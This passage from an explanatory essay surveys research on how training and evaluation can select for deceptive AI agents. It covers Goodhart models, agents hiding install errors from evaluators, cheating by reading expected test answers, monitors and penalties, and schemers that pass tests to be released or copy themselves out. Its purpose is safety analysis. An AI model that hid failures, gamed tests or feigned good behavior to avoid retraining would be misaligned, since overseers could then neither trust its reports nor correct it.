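*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) also treats capability and deception as separate quantities, but links them through a correlation that the experimenter can adjust. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", meaning pieces of information that influence its behavior. Every belief has a true value v, which is its effect on the world, and a test signal a, which is how good it looks in an evaluation. A belief counts as deceptive if v is negative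 and a is positive. Models that score well on the test leave more descendants, which inherit their beliefs.

In the simplest version, v and a follow normal distributions centered on zero, with a correlation of ρ. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

This gives a deceptive share before selection of 25% when the test is uncorrelated with true value (ρ = 0), about 17% at ρ = 0.5, about 10% at ρ = 0.8, and zero at ρ = 1. After selection, the average share was 34.7% at ρ = 0 and fell steadily to zero at ρ = 1. Selection with an uninformative test thus increased the deceptive share by about ten percentage points. In that case, half of the beliefs with a positive signal are harmful, so removing beliefs with a negative signal raises the deceptive share even though the filter does not favor harm.

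Eicher calls the basic conclusion, that a better test leaves fewer deceptive beliefs, relatively trivial. Less obviously, the strength of selection hardly affected the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19.0% and 21.4% across all the settings tried. Stronger selection mostly brought the population to its final state sooner.

A second version draws beliefs from three clusters: benign, deceptive and neutral. Benign and deceptive beliefs have the same average test signal (0.7) but opposite average values (0.7 and −0.7). Neutral beliefs are low on both. When deceptive beliefs made up 10% of the initial population, they made up 31.8% of the final one.

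The two percentages are not directly comparable. The 10% is the share of beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the 31.8% is the share of all beliefs with a negative value and a positive signal, some of which can come from the neutral cluster. If the benign and neutral clusters started out equal in size, and selection removed every neutral belief and nothing else, the deceptive cluster would grow from 10% to 18%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the edges of the other clusters. In the odds formula, typical benign and deceptive beliefs have equal pass rates here, so both gain on neutral beliefs but not on each other.

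Mutation, which replaces some inherited beliefs with random new ones, made the test less trustworthy. Under the strongest selection, average test scores were 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. But with mutation, average true value fell slightly as selection grew stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083.

Eicher then compared several ways of improving the test. Coverage-based testing alone did not significantly change test scores. Gradually improving the correlation between signal and value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. Combining better discernment with mutation and tests that adapt to the beliefs they detect produced the largest reduction, 8.7 points. With this combination, test scores stayed about level and true value rose. Adaptive tests alone lowered true value.

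Eicher defines "coverage" as the share of all beliefs that at least one test question can activate. A deceptive belief can be activated and still score highly, so a test with 100% coverage in this sense may recognize no deviation. Coverage in the odds formula also requires recognition, which in the simulation depends on ρ.

The simulation provides little evidence of how large these effects would be in real agents. Its beliefs act independently, their values are mostly fixed, and the starting mixture largely determines the outcome unless mutation is switched on.

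### Strict filters and extreme errors

A developer with plenty of runs might hope to solve the problem by being stricter, for example by keeping only the best 1% or 0.01%. Whether this works depends on how often the evaluation makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write a run's score as

U = V + X,

where V is its true value and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

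The result depends on the tail of the error distribution. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, very large errors are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed one, they become rarer much more slowly. Kwa and colleagues assume that V and X are independent and consider only runs that score above a threshold t. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of these runs grows without limit as t rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, with a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, then

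E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V].

That is, the strictest filter does no better than picking runs at random.

In an invented example, half of all runs are useful, with a true value of 1, and the rest are useless, with a true value of 0. The light-tailed error follows a standard normal distribution. The heavy-tailed error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x².

| Runs kept | Useful share, light-tailed error | Useful share, heavy-tailed error |
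|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Top 10% | 87% | 65% |
| Top 1% | 95% | 55% |
| Top 0.01% | 99% | 50.5% |

With light-tailed error, a useless run needs one more point of luck than a useful run to reach the threshold, and that extra point becomes harder to get as the threshold rises. An error above 4 is about 43 times as rare as an error above 3. With heavy-tailed error, the extra point soon makes little difference. An error above 100 is only about 2% rarer than an error above 99, so nearly as many useless runs as useful ones reach a threshold of 100. The best policy in this example is lenient. It keeps the top 62.5% of runs, and 80% of those are useful.

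For agents, a comparable problem arises when one trick can defeat any number of tests. Listing the tested dates by hand is harder for the calendar agent with 500 tests than with five, but if it can read the expected answers from the test file, the extra tests make cheating no harder, while honest repairs may fail more often. A pass-or-fail score has an upper limit, so it can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but adding tests of the same kind likewise doesn't help.

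As a safeguard in reinforcement learning, developers often penalize a model for moving away from its original behavior, as measured by the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also show that with heavy-tailed error, the model can largely avoid this penalty by producing extremely high-scoring outputs very rarely. With the heavy-tailed error from the example, if the model scores above 10,000 with a probability of 1%, these outputs alone add at least 100 to its average score. If it instead scores above 1,000,000 with a probability of 0.01%, they still add at least 100, but the KL divergence is almost 99% lower. The model's average score can therefore rise without limit while its typical behavior and its true value hardly change.

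This is a worst case, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of it in two open reward models (models that score the outputs of other models), whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. But earlier work by other researchers found that true quality declines when training optimizes too hard against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this decline happens because errors depend on true value, a possibility that their theorems on strict selection exclude by assumption.

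The main objection to the result concerns that assumption. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an essay that presents the same model, calls independence implausible because a proxy typically behaves differently in different domains. The paper itself contains a counterexample in which error that depends on true value undermines selection even though it is light-tailed. True value follows a standard normal distribution. Runs with a true value between −1 and 1 get a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other runs are scored without error. A very high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre run with a large positive error. The paper says that the average true value of the top runs tends to 0 as selection gets stricter. On its assumptions the limit should be 1, because among the runs with error, those worth nearly 1 need the least of it to reach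 a high score. With either limit, stricter selection eventually stops helping.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that true value and error are independent and works out two cases. In one, both are normally distributed and true value varies more. Stricter selection then keeps raising true value, and dependence changes only the size of the gain. If true value has a variance of 2 and error a variance of 1, true value makes up about two thirds of a very high score when the two are independent. That share rises to three quarters if their covariance is −0.5 and falls to three fifths if it is 1.

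In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when true value is low. Selection then drives true value to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had called this the strong form of Goodhart's law, as opposed to the weak form, in which further selection is useless. With one choice of constants, true value averages 1 across all runs but only about 1/m² among runs that score above a high threshold m. Surprisingly, the decline is faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a very large error is then a stronger sign that true value is low.

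This kind of dependence is more plausible than independence for concealed deviation, because agents have more reason to take shortcuts on tasks they can't do. The worst work is therefore likely to be overestimated the most. A developer would need to know which runs are overestimated as well as the tail of the error distribution.

### Evaluators who see only part of a run

The models described so far assume evaluation error without deriving it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives it from what the evaluator can't see. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an agent's runs and the agent learns to produce the kind they prefer. The agent knows everything that happened, but people see only part of it, such as a log file, and have to guess the rest.

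For each run, Lang and colleagues compare its true value with its value in the eyes of the evaluator. The overestimation error is the amount by which the evaluator rates the run too high, and the underestimation error is the amount by which the evaluator rates it too low. They then define two kinds of failure, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that a policy looks better than the best one and increases the average overestimation error.
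- *Overjustification* means that a policy reduces the average underestimation error but has a lower true value. In other words, the agent spends too much on proving that it did well.

They prove that the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if it is not truly among the best and the truly best policy does not look best. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations and that the model learns the evaluator's preferences perfectly.

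The main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs those drivers. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a failure then subtracts a further r points because a hidden failure is worse than a visible one. If the evaluator sees only the driver installation in the log, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA and hidden the failure.

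Suppose the installation works half the time, r is 1, and the evaluator considers both explanations equally likely. After a hidden failure, the evaluator thinks the run is equally likely to be worth 1 or −5 and so values it at −2, although its true value is −5.

| | CUDA installs | CUDA fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors logged, true value | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Errors logged, apparent value | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
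| Errors hidden, true value | 11 | −5 | 3.0 |
| Errors hidden, apparent value | 11 | −2 | 4.5 |

Training therefore favors hiding errors, although doing so is worse for the user. This is called deceptive inflation, and the evaluator produced it by preferring a log with no visible failure, without rewarding dishonesty itself.

More suspicion would remove the advantage of hiding errors if the evaluator's estimated probability of a hidden failure exceeded 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here. If a hidden failure were much worse, with r at 20, the threshold would be 20%.

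But suspicion also hurts honest agents. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1 point. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure, stopping appears to be worth −4.4. An open attempt to install CUDA is worth only −2.5 on average, but the evaluator prefers it because nothing is hidden in the log. The agent therefore learns to make the attempt, which is called overjustification. Coverage doesn't have this effect, because a reader who opens the run and finds a hidden failure penalizes only the deviation, while a suspicious evaluator penalizes every run that looks similar.

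Lang and colleagues tested a training method that accounts for what the evaluator can see. It found the best policy in three of four small test cases. In the fourth, it still learned to hide errors, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed messages. The feedback therefore couldn't show how the evaluator would value the two separately. The method also requires knowing exactly what evaluators believe when they read a log, which nobody knows for real evaluators. The theorem describes the problems that arise when what looks best differs from what is best, but not how often this happens.

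### Penalties and the cost of checking

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, extend this work by adding a monitor that reads the whole run and reports any deception. A verifier checks the report and penalizes the agent if the report is correct. They restate the earlier result as an inequality, in which a worse policy can look best only if it gains at least as much from evaluation error as it loses in true value. In the CUDA example, hiding errors gains 1.5 points from evaluation error and loses 0.5 in true value, which leaves it 1 point ahead.

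They prove that honesty is the only stable outcome if the verifier is perfect and the expected penalty exceeds the gain from evaluation error. The result also holds for an imperfect verifier if its errors are small enough that accurate reports still earn the monitor more than inaccurate ones, and the remaining penalty still outweighs the gain. The proof also assumes that at least one of the best policies is honest, and that the run contains evidence of any deception. The proof doesn't cover an agent whose deviation leaves no trace that the monitor can recognize.

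A larger penalty can make up for low coverage. In the CUDA example, hidden failures occur in half of the runs, so a penalty P with coverage c lowers the agent's average score by Pc/2. P must exceed 2/c to outweigh the 1-point lead. This threshold is 4 points at 50% coverage and 8 points at 25%. A filter that only discards runs can't raise its penalty, so its break-even coverage can be high on hard tasks.

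All of these models also assume that someone keeps checking. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) uses a game in which checking is left to the agents. Deceivers try to make others believe false things, truth-tellers communicate honestly without checking anything, and investigators communicate honestly but give up some payoff to verify what others tell them. A deceiver gains when it meets a truth-teller. When a truth-teller meets an investigator, the truth-teller gets the higher payoff because only the investigator gives some up to verify.

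In a population without deceivers, investigators therefore do worse than truth-tellers, and selection for higher payoffs gradually removes the investigators. Deceivers can then exploit the truth-tellers who remain. Companies that read their agents' runs have a similar incentive to stop. Reading takes time, and when deviations are rare, a competitor that skips it saves money and gets nearly the same results, so companies may read fewer runs just when reading them appears to have worked.

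## Which motives survive when the results look the same

Harris's model adds deception to capability but does not include the motives behind it. An agent could write the list of five dates because it has a habit of fitting code to examples, because it wants a high score, or because it wants developers to trust it so that it has more influence later. The patch is the same in each case, so the filter treats all three agents the same way.

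*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proves a version of this for agents that weigh a task against a second objective. In a sandbox, selection favors the agent that always takes the action the task calls for. This holds whatever objectives the designers built in, because selection depends only on what an agent does.

The odds formula leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a batch contains 90 date lists that come from the habit, nine from agents that want the score and one from an agent that wants influence. If every list is equally likely to pass and equally easy to recognize, the expected proportions after filtering are still 90 to nine to one. All three motives may become more common relative to honest work. Soubki and colleagues use the term "hitchhikers" for traits that spread this way, which aren't rewarded themselves but tend to appear in well-rewarded outputs. The proportions among the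 three motives change only if the motives sometimes produce different results, take different amounts of effort, or differ in how easily training strengthens them.

### A causal graph of selection

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published the behavioral selection model in December 2025 to predict which motives will remain after training. Its basic unit is a *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside the agent that affects its actions. A motive is a cognitive pattern that favors actions the agent expects to bring about a particular result. It need not involve feelings or a long-term plan, so a tendency to close every bracket that the code opens would count.

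The model places possible results on a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. For a coding agent in reinforcement learning, the main path is

actions → tests passed and reviewer's score → reward → influence after training → long-term results.

The reviewer here is another AI model that scores the code. To predict what training will do to a motive, one finds X on the graph and checks whether an agent that is good at bringing about X also gains influence after training. If it does, training strengthens the motive.

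Whether a motive survives sometimes depends on what the agent can do. Suppose the agent wants the log files to show a high reward. If it can edit the log without changing the reward used in training, the edits don't strengthen that motive. If it can't edit the log, its best option is to pass the tests, and training strengthens the motive as much as any other that leads the agent to pass.

Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motive that can earn the highest possible reward:

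| Motive | What the agent wants | Why it writes a patch that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Selection itself, or a close cause of it such as reward | Passing brings reward |
| Scheming | Something that selection makes possible, such as power years later | Passing keeps the agent in use |
| Patchwork of drives | Several things that usually lead to reward, such as passing tests and pleasing the reviewer | Passing tests is one of the things it wants |

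Reward-seeking is the best-known form of fitness-seeking, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that it has no special advantage over the other forms, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. A patchwork of motives can also vary with the setting. Mallen and Shlegeris cite a model studied at Anthropic that pursued reward hacks in coding tasks but behaved well in chat.

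These motives lead to different behavior when the action that earns reward differs from the one that gains influence. Developers can create this situation with what Mallen and Shlegeris call an "honest test", by credibly offering the AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. An agent that wants influence refuses in order to keep its motives hidden, and a schemer has the same reason to refuse.

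Such tests act as another filter, because when a model fails, developers usually retrain it before release. The tests catch reward-seekers and some patchworks, but a schemer will try to pass because it wants to be released. As developers remove more of the motives that the tests expose, well-hidden motives make up a larger share of any bad ones that remain.

Schemers have weaknesses too. They have to tell a real opportunity from a staged one, and a single mistake can get them retrained. They may also give up being selected when something else serves their goal better, such as copying themselves out of the company or making a deal with the developers. In those cases they are less fit than the graph suggests.

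Rewarding good steps instead of good outcomes doesn't change how strongly this graph favors scheming. It weakens motives directed at outcomes, but an agent that wants influence will produce the steps the developers like.

### How many goals lead to scheming

When motives are equally fit, which one prevails depends on the starting mix. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian inference, where a conclusion depends on both the prior probability and the evidence. Selection corresponds to the evidence, and when the evidence supports two motives equally, their relative probability depends only on the prior.

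The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the prior probability of scheming at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). His main argument for expecting scheming, like Christiano's, is that so many goals would motivate it. An agent would benefit from influence whether its long-run goal was more paperclips, more scientific knowledge or less animal suffering. Training might produce one of these goals by chance and then reinforce it, or might push the agent toward one because that is an easy way to improve its score.

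Carlsmith relies on a loose version of this argument, in which the large number of routes to scheming is a reason to take it seriously until something rules it out. A strict version would treat every goal as equally likely and conclude that scheming is almost certain. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme and are trained with standard methods.

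*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) objects that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. Far more functions give the right answer only on the training examples than give the right answer everywhere. By that reasoning, a network trained on thousands of calendar dates would almost never learn the rule for adding a month. In practice, networks often learn such rules, because training doesn't pick functions at random.

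The objection to counting goals seems right, but its reach is limited. The prior probability of scheming is the number of scheming goals multiplied by the average chance that training produces each one. With a thousand such goals, that probability is 0.1% if the average chance is one in a million, and 20% if it is one in 5,000. We can't learn the average chance by counting goals, but the objection doesn't show that it is small. It therefore removes one argument for scheming without providing one against it.

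Evidence on the second factor is mixed. Even after reinforcement learning, current models still resemble the pretrained model they started from, which favors the intended motive if developers have made it prominent in that model. But networks also tend to learn general solutions, and one motive that works everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than a separate drive for every situation. That would favor scheming and fitness-seeking over a patchwork of drives.

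*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that training can't strengthen a motive that never appears, just as it can't strengthen a behavior that never appears. If an agent only ever solves the calendar bug because it wants to help, there is no score-seeking for the reward to reinforce. Developers may therefore have more control over the motives an agent starts with than over what happens to those motives later.

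### What scheming costs

Carlsmith's main argument on the other side is that a schemer has to do extra reasoning. A reward-seeker wants to pass the tests because passing brings reward, but a schemer also has to work out that passing serves a goal far outside the task and watch for opportunities to act on that goal. This takes time and could lower its results.

The extra time matters only if the filter takes effort into account. Suppose every agent gets the same amount of compute, and scheming increases the compute needed for a run by 2% but changes nothing else. The odds of scheming relative to reward-seeking then fall by a factor of 1.02 each round, and after 100 rounds they are about one seventh of their starting value.

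That calculation assumes the agent repeats the reasoning in every run. It could instead use the same quick habits as other agents and reconsider its long-term goal only occasionally. If it does the extra reasoning in one run out of 100, the average disadvantage falls to 0.02%, and 100 rounds reduce the odds by only 2%. But an agent that rarely thinks about its goal may also miss the few opportunities it was waiting for.

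Disuse could be a greater threat to scheming than overhead. If an agent spends all of training getting reward as a means to another goal, training never exercises the part of it that cares about that goal. That part might fade away, leaving an agent that wants reward for its own sake. Mallen and Shlegeris list this among the considerations against scheming.

Behaving well in training helps a schemer only if the goal it is protecting survives the training, a condition that Carlsmith calls *goal-guarding*. If training keeps changing the goal despite the good behavior, the agent that eventually gains influence will want something else, so the original goal gives the schemer little reason to wait. Carlsmith regards this as a serious uncertainty, since nobody knows how stable a network's goals are while training changes the rest of it.

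Developers can also increase this disadvantage, for instance by penalizing long reasoning. A length penalty also lowers honest agents' scores when a task requires careful thought, and it favors shortcuts that take little work. It could therefore reduce scheming while making simple tricks like the date list more common.

### Varied training and skills that transfer

Tasks in a single training environment tend to have the same shortcuts, so a patchwork of a few drives may be all an agent needs. More variety makes a general motive more useful. *Physics of RL* turns this into a mathematical model of reward-seeking. The average reward in one environment is

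R = p·s + (1 − p)·l,

where p is the share of attempts in which the agent reasons about how to get reward. The *reward-seeking skill* s is the average reward of those attempts, and the *local skill* l is the average reward of all the others. If p is 1%, s is 60% and l is 40%, the average reward is 40.2%.

Training can increase this average by changing p or by improving either skill. In the example, training raises p because reward-seeking works better. But 99% of the attempts exercise the local skill, so that skill may catch up before reward-seeking has spread. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts ahead and the local skill improves slowly, or if the two start level and reward-seeking improves much faster.

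With several environments, what the agent learns in one partly carries over to the rest. Suppose there are N similar environments and each passes on a fraction C of its progress to every other. Progress in each environment is then

1 + (N − 1)C

times as fast as it would be alone. With 100 environments and a transfer of 10%, it is 10.9 times as fast. At a transfer of 0.1% it is only 1.1 times as fast. Reasoning such as "what would the grader accept here?" can apply to almost any task, while knowing the quirks of one date library helps with little else.

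A simplified calculation shows how many different environments reward-seeking needs to become common. As in Geodesic's model, a rare habit grows slowly at first. While p, the share of attempts that use reward-seeking, is small, 1/p falls at a rate proportional to reward-seeking's lead over the local skill. Suppose 1/p falls by 20 in one environment before the local skill catches up. Starting from 1%, 1/p goes from 100 to about 80, so p reaches only about 1.2%. But if reward-seeking transfers at 10% and the local skill doesn't transfer, reward-seeking reaches half of all attempts after about 45 environments. If p starts at 0.1%, it takes about 500 environments, and at 0.01% about 5,000.

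So in this example, a habit that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as much variety. The simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar pattern, since plotting the required number of environments against the starting share gives a roughly straight line when both are on logarithmic scales. The pattern held when environments differed from each other and agents transferred more between similar ones. The number of environments in those simulations has little meaning for real training, because the author rescaled the distances between environments to put the results in a convenient range.

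The model makes strong assumptions. It sorts every attempt into one of two types, and it assumes that skill gained without thinking about reward is no help when the agent does think about reward. But an agent that wants the reward for fixing a bug still has to know how to fix it. If this skill also helped reward-seeking in the model, reward-seeking would be more likely to prevail.

One reader objected that reward-seeking built on ordinary skill isn't worth the effort, and wanted the model to account for that effort. But this could also favor reward-seeking, however rare it is at first, if it replaces many separate skills and lets an agent perform equally well with less to learn. The same reader noted that arithmetic also transfers between tasks, and it isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore also strengthen honest general abilities, such as reading a bug report carefully or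 testing one's own patch.

In another discussion, about what the model predicts about harm, the author replied that a reward-seeker could behave perfectly well, for example if it asks what a good grader would want when no grader exists. It could also behave very badly. The model predicts when reasoning about reward will spread, but not what that reasoning will lead to in a new setting.

### From toy model to measurement

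Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) replaces some of these assumptions with measurable quantities. Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on a range of training pipelines and models. The framework is meant to make claims about scheming or reward-seeking testable, and to let developers act on the pressure that produces a bad trait instead of only suppressing the trait.

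The framework also predicts that more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, even when total compute stays fixed. The toy model doesn't address this, because it assumes training continues until nothing changes. Splitting a fixed budget among 100 environments leaves each with a hundredth of the practice. A skill that doesn't transfer then improves at 1% of its former speed, but if 10% of the practice in each environment carries over to the others, the skill improves at about 11% of its former speed.

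Developers normally want variety because it makes agents more capable and keeps them from memorizing particular tests. If the prediction is right, variety also makes agents more likely to learn how graders work. The size of this drawback would depend on how often the starting model reasons about reward and how much better it performs when it does.

### Changing a motive without changing the behavior

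If several motives can produce the same behavior, developers might try to encourage a harmless one. *Inoculation prompting* does this by telling the agent during training that a particular hack is allowed. An agent that uses the hack is then following an instruction, so training should strengthen obedience instead of a desire for reward. *Fitness-Seekers* lists this as one technique that could bring an aligned motive close to maximum fitness.

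Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, doubts that anyone can tell in advance whether training with the prompt will work. Training might instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to features of the environments where the prompt appears. The model's behavior during training would look the same either way, so it wouldn't reveal which had happened.

In Puria's second example, developers remove an agent's general knowledge about automated graders to make it less interested in scores. At present, agents that seek scores tend to follow automated graders to the letter, but may pay more attention to intentions when a person is judging. An agent that knew less about graders might lose this distinction and treat people just as literally, which would make its work for them worse. Puria doesn't consider this the most likely outcome, but nobody can currently rule it out. Removing knowledge of specific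 tests seems safer to Puria, because it makes those tests harder to recognize without changing the agent's general picture of who is judging it.

### What the graph leaves out

The graph depends on the assumption that developers select behavior and that the selected behavior determines the agent's motives. Mallen later wrote that he should have made the assumption's limits clearer. Most importantly, the graph omits reflection. An agent that thinks about its own goals may revise them, for instance because two conflict or because it decides that one was an accident of training. Mallen thinks reflection might turn out to be the main source of AI motives.

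He compares it to human culture. Evolution gave people drives such as curiosity and a desire for status, but much of what a person wants comes from ideas that spread long after those drives evolved. Similarly, an idea might spread among agents that share a memory or exchange messages because they keep passing it on, even if it has no effect on their scores. Agents still lose track of what they are doing in very long tasks, which limits this kind of spread for now.

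The order of events can matter too. Suppose an agent tries a crude reward hack early in training, gets caught a few times and learns to avoid anything like it. It may then never discover a subtler version that would have earned more reward. In that case, a graph of the final incentives would wrongly predict that the agent uses the subtler hack.

### From a lucky trick to a strategy

Selection can move an agent from accidental to strategic concealment if understanding the filter improves its results, which depends on how much the filter changes. Suppose one coding agent has a habit that passes familiar kinds of tests 90% of the time and always fails unfamiliar ones. A second agent studies how each task will be graded and passes both kinds 85% of the time. The first agent does better when all the tests are familiar, but the second does better once more than about 6% of the tasks have unfamiliar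 tests.

Honest work that passes 60% of the time overtakes the habit when a third of the tests are unfamiliar, but it never overtakes the strategic agent if selection uses results alone. Varying the tests therefore removes accidental concealment but not strategic concealment, which would take coverage of at least 29% to control. These numbers are invented, and an agent that studies the grading may well take longer or reveal its strategy in its reasoning.

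Some evidence suggests that real agents move in this direction. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehavior of current agents as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run sided with the grader more often. However, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) could not reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3.

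Selection by results provides no comparable push from reward-seeking to scheming. An agent that wants the reward and one that wants influence in ten years both benefit from studying the grader, and both submit the same patch. A long-term goal has to come from somewhere else, such as the pretrained model, a chance event in training or the agent's own reflection. But once an agent has such a goal, tests before release can favor it over reward-seeking, because a schemer has a reason to behave well when a test tempts it to cheat.

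## Mimicry in animals and weeds

The models so far use invented or simplified numbers. Biology has examples for both sides from real populations that went through a filter for many generations. Some harmless snakes and useless weeds spread because they looked like something else. Rye began as a weed among wheat and became a crop.

### Harmless prey that look dangerous

In 1862 the British naturalist Henry Bates proposed that some harmless species survive because they resemble species that predators avoid. Biologists call this *Batesian mimicry*. The dangerous species is the *model* and the harmless one is the *mimic*. In the southeastern United States, for example, the eastern coral snake is a model. It has deadly venom and rings of red, yellow and black. Its mimic, the scarlet kingsnake, has similar rings but no venom.

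The predator filters snakes by appearance, and the ones it leaves alone pass on their colors. A kingsnake doesn't have to know anything about coral snakes for this to work. Selection can produce similar behavior in software. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) describes digital organisms that evolved to stop replicating while being tested.

Suppose a predator meets a ringed snake and can't tell which kind it is. Let m be the share of mimics among all ringed snakes, G the value of eating a mimic, and L the cost of attacking a model. On average, attacking pays when

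mG > (1 − m)L, or equivalently m > L/(G + L).

| Cost of a bad meal, compared with the gain from a good one | Share of mimics above which attacking pays |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 9 times | 90% |
| 99 times | 99% |

The threshold is higher if the predator has something else to eat. If a bad meal harms the predator four times as much as a good one benefits it, and the predator could use the same time to catch other prey worth a quarter of a good meal, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of a good meal is above 85%.

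Mimicry therefore protects less well as mimics become common. If attacking a coral snake harms a predator four times as much as eating a mimic benefits it, predators do best to avoid all ringed snakes while fewer than 80% are mimics, so the mimics can multiply. Above 80%, predators do better by attacking, and the mimics start to decline. Coral snakes suffer too, because their rings no longer keep predators away.

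The odds formula for AI agents has no such brake unless the developer checks more as concealed deviations spread.

Predators don't have to learn this rule individually. A predator can't learn from a coral snake bite that kills it, but some predators avoid the snake's pattern from birth. Natural selection among predators can produce the same result as learning, although it takes generations to respond to a change in the number of mimics.

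The rule also doesn't explain some cases. It suggests that a mimic with a choice of models should copy the most common and most toxic model, but in one group of poison frogs the edible species resembles the less toxic and less abundant of two models.

### Clay snakes with and without the real one

Where there are no coral snakes, every ringed snake is a mimic, so the share of mimics exceeds any threshold and the ringed pattern should give no protection. David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig tested this prediction in an experiment published in *Nature* in March 2001. UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) presented the experiment as new evidence for natural selection.

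According to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, the researchers made snakes out of modeling clay, which keeps bite marks, and put three at each site. One had the kingsnake's rings, one had the same colors in lengthwise stripes, and one was plain brown. The striped snake showed whether predators simply avoided bright colors. After a month they collected the snakes, and Karin Pfennig scored the attacks without knowing where each snake had been.

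If predators ignored the pattern, a third of the attacks would fall on ringed snakes.

| Area | Share of attacks on ringed snakes | Attacks per ringed snake, compared with the average of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, coral snakes present | about 13% | 0.3 times |
| Arizona, coral snakes absent | about 50% | 2 times |
| North Carolina, coral snakes absent | 65% | 3.7 times |

Bright rings protected the mimics where coral snakes lived but harmed them elsewhere, probably by making them easy to see. In Arizona's Chiricahua Mountains, coral snakes live only at lower elevations, and predators behaved differently at sites within about three miles of each other.

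Accounts of the figures vary, but those from Indiana Public Media point in the same direction: 6% with coral snakes and 50% without them in the southeastern part of the experiment. Because the experiment compared places with and without coral snakes, it supports the direction of the attack rule but provides little evidence of where the threshold lies.

### Why many mimics stay imperfect

The scarlet kingsnake is an imperfect mimic of the coral snake. Red touches yellow on a coral snake and black on a kingsnake, and people in North Carolina have a rhyme that helps them tell the two apart. One might therefore expect the kingsnake to have evolved the coral snake's ring order long ago.

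Later research on the same species found no such selection. Kingsnakes that already matched the coral snake in other respects gained no further advantage from matching its ring order. The researchers suggested that kingsnakes evolved only the signals they needed to deceive predators, and that the remaining differences persisted because predators have a limited ability to tell the snakes apart.

How closely a mimic must resemble its model also depends on how common the model is. Coral snakes are rare at the northern edge of their range, and another study suggests that selection there favors only the best mimics. The attack rule can explain this. Suppose that looking slightly wrong triples the odds that a ringed snake is a mimic. If half of all ringed snakes are mimics, the chance that this one is a mimic rises to 75%, and a predator that should attack only above 80% should still leave it alone.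 If 70% are mimics, the chance rises to 87.5%, so the predator should attack the poor copies but still spare the good ones.

The list of five dates in the calendar task is a poor copy in this sense, and it doesn't need to be better as long as the developer only runs the tests.

### Weeds that farmers selected by weeding

Batesian mimicry differs from an outcome filter because a predator wants to avoid the species being mimicked, while a developer wants more faithful runs. Weeds that mimic crops are a closer match, because a farmer wants the crop, pulls up whatever doesn't look like it, and unintentionally spares the weeds that do.

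This is *Vavilovian mimicry*, named after the Soviet plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov. McElroy explains in *Vavilovian Mimicry* (2014) that it involves a crop, a weed and an "operator" (a person, animal or machine) that separates the two.

Some operators check only one property. Winnowing separates seeds by how they move through the air, and a winnowing machine throws the seeds of gold-of-pleasure, a weed of flax fields, as far as flax seeds. Common vetch, a weed among lentils, normally has round seeds, but one form has flat seeds like a lentil's. When researchers crossed the two forms, round seeds outnumbered flat ones by three to one in the second generation, the usual sign that a single gene controls the trait. One small genetic change was apparently enough to get vetch past the sorting, and the plant was otherwise unchanged.

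The most detailed genetic evidence comes from barnyard grass in rice fields. Ordinary barnyard grass sprawls and has reddish stems, but one form grows upright and has green stems, so its seedlings look like rice. Farmers in Asia traditionally weeded their paddies by hand, removing the plants that stood out.

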